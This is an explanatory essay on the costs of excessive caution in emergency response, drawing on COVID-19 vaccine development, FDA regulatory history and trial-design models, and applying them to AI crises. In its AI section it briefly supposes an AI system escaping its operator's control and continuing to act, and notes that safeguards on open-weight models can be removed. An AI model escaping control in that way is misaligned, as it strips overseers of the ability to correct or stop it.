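# Costs of excessive caution in emergency response, and what they teach for AI crises

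## Emergency decisions and the two ways they go wrong

Excessive caution in an emergency means waiting for more evidence when the delay does more harm than the evidence would do good. Public health officials face this problem whenever a disease spreads faster than anyone can test a remedy, and the people who build and regulate artificial intelligence (AI) now face a version of it. The COVID-19 pandemic is a well-documented recent case.

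Chinese authorities shared the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on January 11, 2020. Two days later, by Moderna's account, the company and researchers at the US National Institutes of Health settled the design of their vaccine. Americans outside clinical trials first got a COVID-19 vaccine on December 14, eleven months later.

Manufacture and testing filled those months. Moderna finished its first batch for human use on February 7 and shipped it on February 24, after laboratory checks. The first volunteer received an injection on March 16. *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines* puts the time from design to human trial at 63 days. Human testing runs in three phases. Phase 1 gives the product to a small group of healthy people, usually fewer than 100, to look for side effects as the dose rises. Moderna (2020) tested three dose levels on 45 adults in its phase 1 trial.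 Phase 2 enrolls dozens to hundreds of people to look for common short-term side effects and signs that the product works. Phase 3 enrolls hundreds to thousands, and Moderna planned one of 30,000 people to start on July 27. For a vaccine, phase 3 is normally a field trial, in which researchers wait for volunteers to catch the disease in ordinary life, then compare the vaccinated with the unvaccinated.

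This was already very fast. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, interviewed the six companies in the US vaccine program. According to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), the companies overlapped trial phases that normally run one after another and began large-scale manufacturing before the results were in. One company gave itself three weeks to review phase 2 data, which might normally take it six months.

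The vaccine existed in January 2020, but the time that followed was not all delay, because nobody yet knew whether it would protect anyone. The program backed six candidates on three technologies because any of them might fail. A year later, two had authorization and one had not yet started its phase 3 trial. Still, the United States had recorded about 449,000 COVID-19 deaths by early February 2021, so saving even a few weeks could have mattered a great deal.

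### Two errors

A countermeasure is anything people use to limit the harm of an emergency, such as a vaccine, a test, a software patch or a restriction on an AI model. Whoever controls its release can make two mistakes. They can withhold a countermeasure that works, so that people it would have protected come to harm, or they can release one that fails or does harm of its own. *Improving the FDA* (Rinehart, 2023), a critique of the US Food and Drug Administration, uses statisticians' terms for these mistakes, calling it a Type I error to approve a bad drug and a Type II error to fail to approve a good one.

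More testing makes a bad release less likely, but it also keeps a good product unused for longer. No amount of testing brings the risk of a bad release to zero, as the COVID-19 vaccines showed. After the rollout began, a federal reporting system recorded 11.1 cases of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, per million doses of the Pfizer/BioNTech vaccine. At that rate, a trial of 30,000 people would on average find less than one case, even if every participant received two doses of the real vaccine. The trials had also excluded people with a history of severe reactions to vaccines. Only mass use could reveal how common the reaction was, and officials could then respond with a warning on the fact sheet.

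So the choice is always about how much evidence is enough. That depends on the cost of delay and the value of information. The cost of delay is the harm that occurs because a useful countermeasure arrives later than it could have. The value of information is how much waiting for further evidence is likely to improve the decision. A formula can weigh the two against each other, but officials have rarely decided that way, partly because of who gets blamed.

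### Who gets the blame

A person injured by an approved drug can be identified and has a doctor and often a lawyer, but a person who died because a drug came a year late usually looks like any other victim of the disease. Rinehart quotes the economist Alex Tabarrok, who describes these dead as lying in an "invisible graveyard." The philosopher Jessica Flanigan, arguing for faster vaccine trials in Cato Unbound in 2021, wrote that officials believed they were protecting people by waiting for standard trials, "but the real risk is excessive caution."

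Half a century ago, the FDA's own leadership made the same complaint as these critics. In *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977), the political scientist David Seidman quotes FDA commissioner Alexander Schmidt, who said that congressional hearings to criticize the approval of a drug had been so frequent over ten years that the agency had not tried to count them. For hearings into a failure to approve a drug, Schmidt said, "we are unable to find one instance" in the agency's history. An official who reads that record learns that it is safer to decide slowly.

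Pressure also comes from drug companies, which want approvals and have the money to press for them. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader told a Senate hearing that industry's influence was a thousand times that of consumer groups. Seidman therefore judges that a theory of pressure can explain an agency that is too lax as easily as one that is too strict. The theory gives a reason to check for delay, but it cannot show that a particular delay was a mistake.

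Decision-makers also have a good reason to fear a bad release, because it can make people less willing to use the next good one. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written extensively on the FDA, made this case on the podcast Conversations with Tyler (2021). In the summer of 2020, while the FDA was under pressure to approve COVID-19 treatments quickly, surveys showed willingness to take a vaccine falling by 10 to 15 percentage points. Carpenter argued that if the agency had approved a vaccine that September or October, tens of millions of people would have refused it. The host, the economist Tyler Cowen, answered that Britain had approved vaccines sooner and had some of the lowest vaccine hesitancy in the world. Carpenter replied that the British trust their health service in a way Americans do not. Neither could test his claim, and polls about a hypothetical vaccine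 are weak evidence of what people do when a real one arrives. But a regulator's reputation does affect how many people use what it approves, so an estimate of the harm from delay is too high if it assumes everyone will take the product.

### Thalidomide and the law of 1962

The modern American drug approval system grew out of the release of a harmful drug, thalidomide, mostly in other countries. Doctors in western Europe gave the sedative for morning sickness as well, and it caused birth defects in thousands of babies. In the United States, FDA medical officer Frances Kelsey held up the application because she judged that the manufacturer had not tested the drug adequately, and President Kennedy gave her a medal for it.

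The United States escaped more narrowly than the medal suggests. Under a 1938 law, a company had to show that a drug was safe, and it could begin selling after sixty days unless the FDA objected. Drugs under investigation were exempt, and Seidman reports that the manufacturer used this exemption to give more than 2.5 million tablets to 1,200 physicians, who gave them to about 20,000 patients, 624 of them reported as pregnant. Ten deformed babies were born to women who took these tablets early in pregnancy. Physicians were not legally required to tell patients that the drug was experimental.

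Senator Estes Kefauver already had a drug bill before Congress, but it was aimed largely at prices and lacked support. According to *Orphans in the Market*, a history of drug policy, thalidomide revived the bill, and Congress passed a much-changed version in October 1962. The Kefauver-Harris Amendments required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, gave the FDA control over testing in humans, and ended automatic approval after sixty days. As one indication of the change, the drug company Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages for a product in 1938 and about 72,000 for an anesthetic in 1968.

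The remedy fitted the disaster poorly. Thalidomide worked as a sedative but was unsafe, and Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* points out that the FDA could have rejected it under the 1938 rules. Hooper and Henderson, writing for the Cato Institute (2024), add that the agency was still reviewing thalidomide when the news broke and had not rejected it. They cite two drug researchers who thought that even the 1962 rules would not have kept it off the market, though this is a guess about tests nobody ran. The tighter control of experimental use, however, did address something that had gone wrong in America.

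In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the law caused patients a net loss comparable to a tax of 5 to 10 percent on their prescriptions. He reasoned that if doctors before 1962 had been prescribing useless drugs in the belief that they worked, demand for a new drug should have dropped over its first few years as doctors found out. It hardly dropped, so he concluded that the law had little waste to prevent and put the savings at roughly $100 million a year. He then used trends from before 1962 to predict how many new drugs would have appeared without the law. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan 2021) summarizes the estimated effect as a fall from 41 new drugs a year to 16. Peltzman valued the lost drugs and lost information at $300–400 million a year, and the loss from weaker competition at another $50 million.

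The prediction is the weak point. In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas objected that Peltzman had attributed the whole shortfall to the law, when other things had changed in the same years. Thalidomide had frightened doctors and companies away from new drugs, safety testing had become more elaborate, and the easier discoveries may have been used up. They therefore compared the United States with Britain, whose regulatory system was very different. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. They used the British decline to measure the effect of everything except the law, and calculated that the 1962 amendments had still multiplied the average cost of a new drug by 2.3. They regarded this as a low estimate, because some of the British decline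 probably came from regulation too.

Peltzman was therefore right about the direction of the effect but wrong about its size. The number of lives lost as a result is a separate question. Peltzman's own work on safety was speculative, and it found that the law had so far neither prevented much harm nor held back any extraordinary advance. Carpenter argues that a patient who recovers cannot tell whether the drug was the cause, so a company that could sell without approval would have little reason to pay for a proper trial and could simply advertise. On this view, the approval requirement produces much of the evidence that its critics use to judge which drugs were worth having.

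Peltzman's 1973 Senate testimony shows how hard it is to argue on behalf of people nobody can identify. Senator Gaylord Nelson demanded that Peltzman name "just one significant drug entity" that Britain had and America lacked. Peltzman declined, saying that he was an economist, not a pharmacologist, and that his argument rested as much on drugs that companies had never developed. Nelson called the study useless. The pharmacologist William Wardell then compared the drugs on sale in the two countries one by one and named those that America lacked. In 1974 the head of the FDA's drug bureau withdrew the agency's claim that Americans were missing nothing. By then the agency had also found that it had approved no new cardiovascular drug between 1968 and 1972, which staff attributed largely to one distrustful reviewer. Comparison with a place that moved sooner remains one of the best ways to show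 the harm done by delay.

### Emergency authorization and the two kinds of test

Peltzman and Wardell wrote about ordinary times. US law now has a separate route for emergencies, the emergency use authorization. Once the health secretary has declared an emergency, the FDA may permit an unapproved product if the evidence shows that it may be effective and that its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks. This standard is lower than the one for full approval, but the agency can ask for more evidence, as it did when it asked for phase 3 results for COVID-19 vaccines. The two vaccines it authorized in December 2020 had shown about 95 percent efficacy, with a median of two months of safety follow-up. A full license typically requires at least six months of follow-up, though most side effects appear within six weeks.

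The same route covers diagnostic tests, which came in two main forms during the pandemic. A PCR test copies the virus's genetic material many times, so it can detect even a trace, but it usually needs a laboratory, and results can take a day or more. An antigen test detects the virus's proteins. It is cheap, works at home and gives a result in minutes, but it misses more infections, especially when a person carries little virus. It can still be the more useful test when PCR results are slow, because a result is much less useful if it arrives after the patient has infected others.

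### What counts as an AI emergency

An AI model is a program whose behavior depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets by training it on data. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Many developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, so they can alter the model or cut off a user. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Safeguards make a model refuse dangerous requests or let the provider block them. They work best where the provider controls access, because someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine can often remove them.

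An AI emergency is a fast-moving event in which an AI system, or its misuse, threatens serious harm and someone must act before the facts are clear. Examples would include criminals using a model to break into hospital networks faster than engineers can repair them, or a system escaping its operator's control and continuing to act. Gradual job loss to automation would not qualify, however serious it became, because governments would have time to study it before acting.

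Both errors also apply to AI crises, but there "caution" can mean either acting quickly or waiting. A new drug stays off the market until an official approves it, so a cautious regulator waits. An AI model, however, may already have millions of users when someone raises an alarm. If the countermeasure is to restrict the model, officials worried about the model will want to act quickly, while those worried about a needless restriction will ask for more evidence. The model can also be the countermeasure, if defenders need it to find and repair vulnerable software.

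Both worries arise in real decisions in 2026. The US government's June 2026 order restricting an AI model raised the question of acting on thin evidence, and decisions about when to give defenders the most capable models raise the question of acting too late. Attackers do not have to wait for anyone's approval, and a restriction imposed after a model's weights are public cannot recall them. But a mistaken restriction can take a model away from engineers who are using it to fix vulnerabilities.

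## Estimating what each day of delay costs

A short calculation shows how long it is worth waiting for evidence. Suppose officials have a countermeasure that works with probability p, and researchers need T days to find out whether it does. If it works, each day of delay causes c deaths. If it fails, using it does harm L, which includes side effects and the harm from neglecting better remedies.

Officials who release the countermeasure at once make a mistake only if it fails, so their expected loss is (1 − p)L. Officials who wait lose something only if it works. They then lose T days of benefit, so their expected loss is pcT. Waiting therefore pays only if:

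(1 − p)L > pcT

If c is 1,000 deaths a day, L is 20,000 deaths and p is 0.9, immediate release leads to 2,000 expected deaths and each day of waiting leads to 900, so it is worth waiting up to about 2 days for an answer. If p is 0.5, immediate release leads to 10,000 expected deaths and each day of waiting to 500, so it is worth waiting up to 20 days. The rule can also be used to find the assumptions behind a decision. Someone who waits 60 days when p is 0.9 and c is 1,000 is acting as if a failed countermeasure would kill more than 540,000 people.

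The estimate of p has to come from earlier trials and the record of similar products. Statisticians call such a starting estimate a prior. In response to the objection that a prior is only a subjective belief, *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) argues that the FDA's draft guidance treats the prior as information from before the study. Conventional trials already use such information, for instance to decide how many people to enroll.

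### Weak evidence, withdrawal and partial use

Real studies are rarely decisive. Suppose a trial gives the right verdict nine times out of ten, whether or not the countermeasure works, and that a working countermeasure would still save 50,000 lives after the trial ends. Waiting for the trial then prevents only 90 percent of the harm from releasing a bad countermeasure, and it adds a 10 percent chance of rejecting one that works. At p = 0.5, the longest worthwhile wait drops from 20 days to 13.

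At p = 0.9, waiting for a trial is never worthwhile, because officials should release the countermeasure whatever the result. Even after a bad result, it would still have an even chance of working, and releasing it would save 25,000 lives on average and cause 10,000 deaths. A study that could not change a decision has no value for that decision, even if its results are instant.

The option to withdraw a countermeasure changes the result in the other direction. Suppose the 20,000 deaths from a failed countermeasure would occur evenly over 100 days, and officials can stop using it as soon as the evidence arrives. A bad release then causes 200 deaths a day until that point, rather than all 20,000. Both kinds of loss are proportional to T, so T drops out of the comparison, and immediate use is better whenever p is above one in six. This holds only if researchers can still collect good evidence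 once the product is in use, and only for harm that stops when use stops, whereas an injection cannot be undone. If half the harm comes at once and the rest accumulates over the 100 days, waiting is again better at p = 0.5, for up to 11 days. Irreversible harm is an even larger concern with AI.

Officials can also release a countermeasure to some people first. This helps when some people face greater risks than others, as is usually the case. If everyone faced the same risks, the expected result would only fall between those of full release and waiting. Suppose a tenth of the population accounts for half of the deaths from the disease, while a bad countermeasure would harm everyone equally. At p = 0.5, waiting for trial results is worthwhile for up to 4 days for the high-risk group and up to 36 days for everyone else. If a trial takes two weeks, the best course is to treat the high-risk group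 now and make the others wait.

### When the harm is growing

So far c has been constant, but early in an epidemic it rises every day. If cases double every d days, they multiply by 2^(T/d) in T days. With a doubling time of 3 days, a week's delay multiplies cases by 2^(7/3), or about five. If daily deaths start at 1,000 and grow at the same rate, more than 15,000 people die during a week of waiting, instead of 7,000. At p = 0.5, the longest worthwhile wait falls from 20 days to between 7 and 8. At p = 0.9 it hardly changes, because a wait of about two days leaves little time for growth.

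*Inferring change points in the spread of COVID-19* estimates that the virus initially had a spreading rate of 0.41 a day and a recovery rate of 0.12 in Germany, which implies that cases doubled about every 2.4 days. According to *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic*, a review, introducing social distancing in Germany five days earlier or later would have changed the total number of cases at least threefold. The review also describes a model by Yang and colleagues that predicted 40,991 cases by the end of April if measures came five days early and 351,874 if they came five days late.

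*Challenges in control of COVID-19* (Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues, 2021) describes two difficulties, the short doubling time and the long delay before an intervention shows any effect. Official figures lag too. If nine days pass between an infection and its appearance in the statistics, and cases double every three days, new infections are already eight times the reported number. An official who bases c on today's figures will therefore set it too low.

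No epidemic grows like this for long, since people become more careful and fewer are left to infect. So the doubling formula is a guide only for the first few weeks. To estimate the harm from a delay of months, researchers need a model of the whole epidemic.

### What earlier COVID-19 vaccines would have saved

Więcek, Johnston and colleagues (2023) built such a model for the United Kingdom and the United States in *Vaccines at Velocity*. They worked for 1Day Sooner, which campaigns for human challenge trials, so they had an interest in finding that speed matters, but they also published several results that weaken the case for speed.

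The model divides the population by age and vaccination status and moves people between five states: susceptible, exposed, infected, recovered and dead. Immunity lasts about 250 days on average after infection and about 150 days after vaccination. The team adjusted the model until it reproduced each country's reported deaths, given the vaccinations that had taken place. They then moved the start of vaccination 30, 60 or 90 days earlier, kept everything else the same and counted the difference in deaths. They repeated this with 100 sets of assumptions about how well the vaccines worked and how long protection lasted.

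The 90-day limit came from the FDA's safety requirement of about two months of follow-up after the second dose for most participants. If large safety trials had started sooner, companies could have met that requirement by late August 2020, roughly three months before Pfizer and Moderna applied for authorization. The team called this timeline very ambitious, and it also depended on proving efficacy by September.

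Starting vaccination earlier would have prevented between 10,000 and 48,000 deaths in the UK and between 53,000 and 130,000 in the US by July 1, 2021. The larger figures are for a start 90 days sooner and equal about half of the UK deaths in the period and a third of the US deaths. The table gives the average results to the nearest thousand. A minus sign means the earlier start led to more deaths.

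| Country | Vaccines sooner by | Deaths averted by July 1, 2021 | Deaths averted by January 1, 2022 | The same, with vaccine demand 10% lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 30 days | 10,000 | 8,000 | −15,000 |
| UK | 60 days | 31,000 | 41,000 | 10,000 |
| UK | 90 days | 48,000 | 65,000 | 40,000 |
| US | 30 days | 53,000 | 45,000 | −50,000 |
| US | 60 days | 116,000 | 121,000 | 23,000 |
| US | 90 days | 133,000 | 175,000 | 80,000 |

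(The paper's text gives 65,000 for the 90-day US gain by January 2022, but its detailed results give 175,230.)

The July figures imply about 1,800 American and 330 British lives lost per day of delay for the first month, so the waiting rule's 1,000 deaths a day is a realistic order of magnitude. The value of a day also depends on when it falls. British cases were already climbing steeply in early winter, so starting only 30 days sooner would have protected few people before the peak. An extra 30 days would have saved twice as many again.

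Supply limited how many American lives an earlier start could save. Starting vaccination 60 days sooner instead of 30 saves another 63,000 lives by July, but starting 90 days sooner instead of 60 saves only 17,000 more. The model assumes that Pfizer and Moderna made 70 million doses in 2020 and would not have made more with earlier approval. According to the paper, supply ran short only in the 90-day case, but its US total for January 1 is 56.1 million doses in both the 60-day and 90-day cases, which suggests that supply ran short in both. Authorization in September would have saved more lives if more doses had been ready to ship.

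The assumption about production is cautious, because companies set their output partly by when they expected approval. The model is generous in assuming, separately for each country, that whichever country approves first gets doses first. In the 90-day case, the two countries together use about 86 million doses by January 1, more than the model's total supply of 70 million. AstraZeneca's vaccine could have filled some of the gap in Britain, but the gains for the two countries cannot simply be added together.

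Deaths later "rebound" because people vaccinated sooner also lose protection sooner, so more of them are vulnerable when the next winter wave arrives. The benefit of a 30-day head start therefore shrinks between July and January in both countries. The uncertainty also grows, and by January 2022 the 95 percent range for a US start 60 days sooner runs from 32,000 extra deaths to 222,000 fewer. The team found these longer-run US results extremely sensitive to how long vaccine protection lasts, which is hard to measure even afterwards.

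Więcek and colleagues also tested what would happen if starting vaccination earlier reduced demand for vaccines. If demand were 10 percent lower until July, most of the benefit would remain, with 40,000 to 116,000 deaths averted in the US and 7,600 to 45,000 in the UK. If it stayed that low until January 2022, a 30-day head start would increase deaths overall, by about 50,000 in the US and 15,000 in the UK. Even a lasting 5 percent drop would wipe out nearly all of the 30-day gain in the US and more than all of it in the UK.

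These results support Daniel Carpenter's warning about public trust, at least for small gains in speed. The team cites surveys in which 39 percent of Americans intended to get vaccinated 90 days before authorization and 41 percent at the time of authorization. Figures in Britain were similarly stable, but none of the people surveyed were reacting to an actual early approval. The test shows that gaining a month by cutting a step the public cares about is not worth it if doing so permanently loses one person in ten. Gaining that month by starting large trials sooner carries much less of that risk.

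The model measures only the benefit of speed. It assumes the same vaccines with the same safety record, so it estimates c but not p or L.

### What speed is worth in money

Więcek and colleagues also roughly calculate whether faster trials would be worth paying for. They suppose a vaccine has a 33 percent chance of success, and that some improvement in testing has a 6 percent chance of bringing approval forward by 30 days, a 3 percent chance of 60 days and a 1 percent chance of 90 days. Multiplying these probabilities by the lives saved in each case gives 3,300 expected lives saved in the two countries. The paper says that spending $100 million on the improvement would cost about $300 per life saved, but this is an arithmetic error, since $100 million divided by 3,300 is about $30,000.

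The corrected figure is still very low. *Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year* (Benjamin, Barnsley and colleagues, 2026) uses a US value of about $10.5 million per life, which economists derive from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. The probabilities in the example are invented and the cost is a guess, but the improvement could cost a hundred times more and still be worthwhile by that standard. A project with a 90 percent chance of gaining no time can still be a good investment, because any time it does gain is worth so much.

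### Why estimates of lives saved differ so much

Any estimate of the harm caused by delay compares what happened with a scenario nobody observed. The dispute over how many lives the COVID-19 vaccines saved shows how much the result depends on the scenario chosen.

*Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) estimated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in 185 countries and territories between December 8, 2020, and December 8, 2021. That figure is based on officially reported deaths, which many countries undercounted. Using excess deaths instead, meaning deaths above the number expected in a normal year, raised the estimate to 19.8 million.

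In 2025 a team led by the Stanford epidemiologist John Ioannidis estimated that COVID vaccines saved 2.5 million lives over a much longer period, 2020 to 2024. That is about 17 million fewer than earlier reports, according to the Washington Times (2025). The new estimate amounts to one death averted for every 5,400 doses, with 90 percent of the benefit among people aged 60 or over, according to HealthDay's *COVID Vaccines Saved More Than 2.5 Million Lives, Mostly Seniors* (2025). The higher estimate by Watson and colleagues amounts to one for every 280 doses. Some of that gap is expected because later doses went to people who already had some immunity, but the longer period should also have produced a larger total.

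Other estimates fall between or near these figures. A working paper described by USC Schaeffer, a health policy center, estimated that vaccination saved 2.4 million lives in 141 countries. *Evaluation of Effectiveness of Global COVID-19 Vaccination Campaign* estimates that it saved more than 1.5 million in just 12 countries before mid-November 2021.

To estimate how many people would have died without vaccines, Watson and colleagues worked out how readily the virus spread in each country over time, then removed the vaccines and left that pattern unchanged. But many governments lifted restrictions because their populations had vaccines. The researchers therefore assumed, in effect, that unprotected people would have gone back to restaurants and offices on the same dates as vaccinated people did. In reality, many would have stayed at home and governments would have kept restrictions in place.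 Watson and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that vaccines appear to have saved the most lives in countries that reopened and far fewer in places that kept strict controls. Some of the estimated 19.8 million lives saved is better understood as the value of reopening safely.

Disagreement about whether vaccines slowed the spread of the virus cannot explain the gap, because Watson and colleagues attribute 79 percent of the lives saved, or 15.5 million, to direct protection of the vaccinated. More of the gap must depend on how many people would have caught the virus, how likely they were to die and how well the vaccines protected them. Watson and colleagues found that assuming a higher death rate among the infected raises the estimate of lives saved, so a lower rate would reduce it.

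The same weakness affects the estimates of delay, because Więcek and colleagues adapted the model that Watson's team used. They assumed that Americans with access to vaccines in October would have been as cautious as Americans actually were that winter. People would have relaxed sooner, so an earlier vaccine would probably have saved fewer lives than they estimated but restored normal life earlier.

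If the estimates of the harm from delay are eight times too high, which is roughly the ratio between the two global figures, a 30-day head start would have saved about 6,700 American lives by July 2021 instead of 53,000. The $100 million improvement in testing would then cost about $240,000 per life, which is still a bargain. Vaccine development as a whole would also still be worth the money. Benjamin and colleagues, who include two of the researchers behind the 2022 estimate and use its results, calculate a return of at least $60 per dollar spent, and an eighth of that is more than $7. Spending money to go faster is therefore justified across the whole range of estimates, but accepting weaker evidence by releasing an unproven product may not be. In the waiting rule, a value of c eight times lower makes the longest worthwhile wait eight times longer, so at p = 0.9 it rises from about 2 days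 to about 18.

### Matching the standard of proof to the disease

The waiting rule implies that regulators should require less evidence when a disease is worse, but the usual standard for drug trials allows a useless drug a 2.5 percent chance of passing, whatever the disease. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated what the figure should be for 25 of the most lethal diseases in the United States.

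The working-paper version, by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), gives each disease a severity score between 0 and 1, based on how many patients die and how much disability the others suffer. That score is used as the harm per patient of rejecting a drug that works. The harm of approving a drug that does not work is set at 0.07 per patient for every disease, based on national data on the harm done by medical treatment. The method also counts the harm a larger trial does to the extra participants who may get a useless drug and to the patients waiting outside the trial. It starts by assuming an even chance that the drug works, then finds the trial size and approval threshold with the lowest total expected harm.

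For pancreatic cancer (severity 0.71), the best trial has 1,027 patients in each group and gives a useless drug a 27.9 percent chance of passing. For influenza (severity 0.20), the figures are 1,744 patients and 6.0 percent. For prostate cancer (severity 0.05), they are 2,414 patients and 1.2 percent, which is stricter than the usual standard. The 2019 version gives ranges of 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer.

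The costs also give a simple test for approval. Once the results are in, approving a drug is worthwhile if the chance that it works, multiplied by the severity of the disease, exceeds the chance that it does not, multiplied by 0.07. A drug for pancreatic cancer passes if it has more than about a 9 percent chance of working. The threshold is 26 percent for influenza and 58 percent for prostate cancer. The FDA's standard is therefore too cautious for some diseases and not cautious enough for others.

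The pattern in these results is more reliable than the exact percentages. The model assumes that a drug has either one fixed benefit or none, and that every useless drug does the same average amount of harm. It also treats approval as permanent and the number of patients as constant. In a growing epidemic, the number of patients rises during the trial, so the method would understate the harm from a long trial. Companies would also respond to a new standard. If more than a quarter of useless drugs for a disease could pass, companies would profit from submitting more of them, and the calculation's assumption that a drug has an even chance of working would soon be too optimistic.

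## Getting proof that a vaccine works: challenge trials and field trials

The waiting rule treats the time needed for an answer as fixed, but researchers can often shorten it. When they do, officials lose less by waiting and have less reason to release something unproven. In 2020 the most debated way to save time was the human challenge trial, in which researchers give volunteers a vaccine or a placebo and then deliberately expose them to the disease. Edward Jenner used this method on a boy in 1796 to test his smallpox vaccine, and modern researchers have used it for influenza, malaria, typhoid, cholera and dengue.

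### How the two kinds of trial work

*Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure* (Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith, March 2020) proposed that a challenge trial could replace the phase 3 field trial of a COVID-19 vaccine.

Before a challenge trial can test a vaccine, researchers have to choose a strain of the virus, and a laboratory has to grow a batch under the quality rules that apply to medicines. Researchers then find the right dose by giving a small amount to a few healthy young people and raising it in steps until most of those exposed become infected, without becoming sicker than people who catch the disease naturally.

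Eyal and colleagues proposed testing the vaccine on about 100 volunteers aged 20 to 45, assigned at random to vaccine or placebo. Once the vaccine had had time to work, staff would expose everyone to the virus in an isolation unit and measure the virus in their throats at least daily. They would expose small groups in turn, because some experimental vaccines against related coronaviruses had made infected animals sicker. If a COVID-19 vaccine did the same in people, staff could stop the trial after it had harmed only a few volunteers.

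A trial in a hundred healthy young adults reveals little about side effects, or about how the vaccine works in the old and sick. Eyal and colleagues therefore added a separate safety study of at least 3,000 vaccinated people, including the elderly and chronically ill, with no deliberate infection.

A field trial needs thousands of people and enough disease around them, but no laboratory virus or dose-finding. *A Cost/Benefit Analysis of Clinical Trial Designs for COVID-19 Vaccine Candidates* (Berry, Berry and colleagues, 2020) sets out how long each step might take. The team included Isakov and Lo, who had earlier calculated approval thresholds for lethal diseases.

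| Step | Field trial, 30,000 people | Challenge trial, 250 people |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare the virus and find the dose | Not needed | 30 to 120 days |
| Enroll volunteers, 250 a day | 120 days | 1 day |
| Give two doses and wait for immunity | 56 days | 56 days |
| Watch for infections | 180 days | 14 days |
| Prepare the license application and wait for the FDA | 120 days | 120 days |
| Total | 476 days | 221 to 311 days |

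The challenge trial also needs a safety study, which has 5,000 people in this version and takes 106 days. Berry and colleagues assumed that it could run during the 120 days of paperwork and review, so it adds no time to the total.

### What the forecast found

Berry and colleagues compared four trial designs under 504 combinations of assumptions about set-up time, vaccine efficacy, the standard of proof, the course of the epidemic and the speed of vaccination. Two of the designs were the traditional field trial and the challenge trial. The third was a field trial with a watching period of 30 to 180 days, set to the best length for the epidemic. The fourth was an adaptive field trial, in which researchers check the results every 30 days and stop as soon as the answer is clear.

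With trials starting on August 1, 2020, and a vaccine that prevents half of infections, the traditional trial led to a license in November 2021. The trial with the optimized follow-up period finished between June and August 2021, the adaptive trial between April and June, and the challenge trial between March and June.

The paper's best-known result is that a challenge trial would prevent 8,000 more US deaths than the next best design, assuming a set-up time of 30 days. The table shows how many deaths each design would prevent compared with having no vaccine, again for a vaccine that prevents half of infections.

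| Course of the epidemic | Adaptive field trial | Challenge trial, 30-day set-up | 60-day set-up | 90-day set-up | 120-day set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictions stay until infections end | 250 | 1,200 | 950 | 750 | 600 |
| People take more care when deaths rise | 25,900 | 34,400 | 24,600 | 17,600 | 12,800 |
| Partial reopening with close monitoring | 59,300 | 75,300 | 58,800 | 45,400 | 34,900 |

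The 8,000 comes from the middle row. There, the challenge trial loses its advantage if set-up takes 60 days, and leads to about 8,000 more deaths than the field trial if set-up takes 90 days. The challenge trial saves more lives at every set-up time only in the top row. Infections in that case are so rare that a field trial takes a long time to count enough of them, but few people die anyway. All these figures also assume 10 million vaccinations a day, about three times the best rate the United States reached.

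The experts Berry and colleagues consulted disagreed about how long a challenge trial would take to set up. Some thought one to two years was realistic. In that case, according to the paper's results, an adaptive field trial would almost always be faster.

### What happened instead

Pfizer and Moderna began enrolling for their field trials on July 27, 2020, five days before the start date in the forecast. Pfizer announced on November 9 that its vaccine worked, and the FDA authorized it on December 11, 137 days after enrollment began. The forecast had been 221 days for the fastest challenge trial and 246 for the fastest field trial.

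One reason was that infections were common. *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies* (Rosenheck, 2022) describes how people worried through the spring and summer that lockdowns would leave too little virus to test a vaccine. Instead, cases rose across the country in September and October, and volunteers caught the virus in their everyday lives.

However, fast authorization saved more time than the fast trial did. Pfizer had its first efficacy result after 105 days, only three weeks sooner than the fastest field trial in the forecast. Part of that gain came from giving the two doses closer together and counting cases sooner after the second. Emergency authorization followed 32 days later, whereas the forecast allowed 120 days for a full license. Pfizer's full license came in August 2021, later than the forecast for an adaptive trial, but by then tens of millions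 of Americans had received the vaccine.

Under Berry and colleagues' assumptions, a challenge trial that started on August 1 with a 30-day set-up would have produced its efficacy result around November 10, a day after Pfizer's. To get the result a month earlier, researchers would have needed a tested virus and dose by late July, and they were far from having either. Johnson & Johnson paid for a challenge strain in the Netherlands and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) ordered one from a laboratory in Colorado, but neither was ready in time to help with the first vaccines. There was no shortage of volunteers. More than 32,000 people had registered their interest with the campaign group 1Day Sooner by July 27.

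A challenge trial can measure efficacy without recruiting tens of thousands of people and waiting for some of them to become infected. It doesn't shorten the weeks between doses, the safety follow-up, the regulator's review or manufacturing. The safety follow-up matters most, because it already requires thousands of vaccinated people. If researchers add an equally large placebo group in a place where the virus is spreading, they have a field trial and can measure efficacy in little extra time. An October result from a challenge trial would have gone unused until the safety data arrived, unless large safety studies had also started sooner.

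None of this was certain in the spring of 2020. If the virus had become scarce or the first vaccines had failed, a ready challenge model (a tested strain and dose) could have been the only quick way to test later ones. Johnson & Johnson took this precaution because its vaccine was months behind and it feared slow recruitment and too few infections. In the end, it enrolled 45,000 people in 12 weeks and received authorization on February 27, 2021. A challenge model can also help researchers choose among dozens of candidates before paying for large trials, or find out whether a smaller vaccine dose would protect people equally well. Preparing one early would therefore have been worthwhile insurance, even though it turned out not to be needed.

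### The ethics of infecting volunteers

Eyal and colleagues base their case on consent and low net risk. Adults may agree to serious risks for the sake of others, as volunteer firefighters and living organ donors do. The proposed volunteers would pass several tests to show that they understood the danger. They would be young and healthy, the vaccine would protect some of them, and all would have priority for the best care. Many would have caught the virus anyway. Eyal and colleagues therefore think taking part might add little to a volunteer's risk, or even reduce it.

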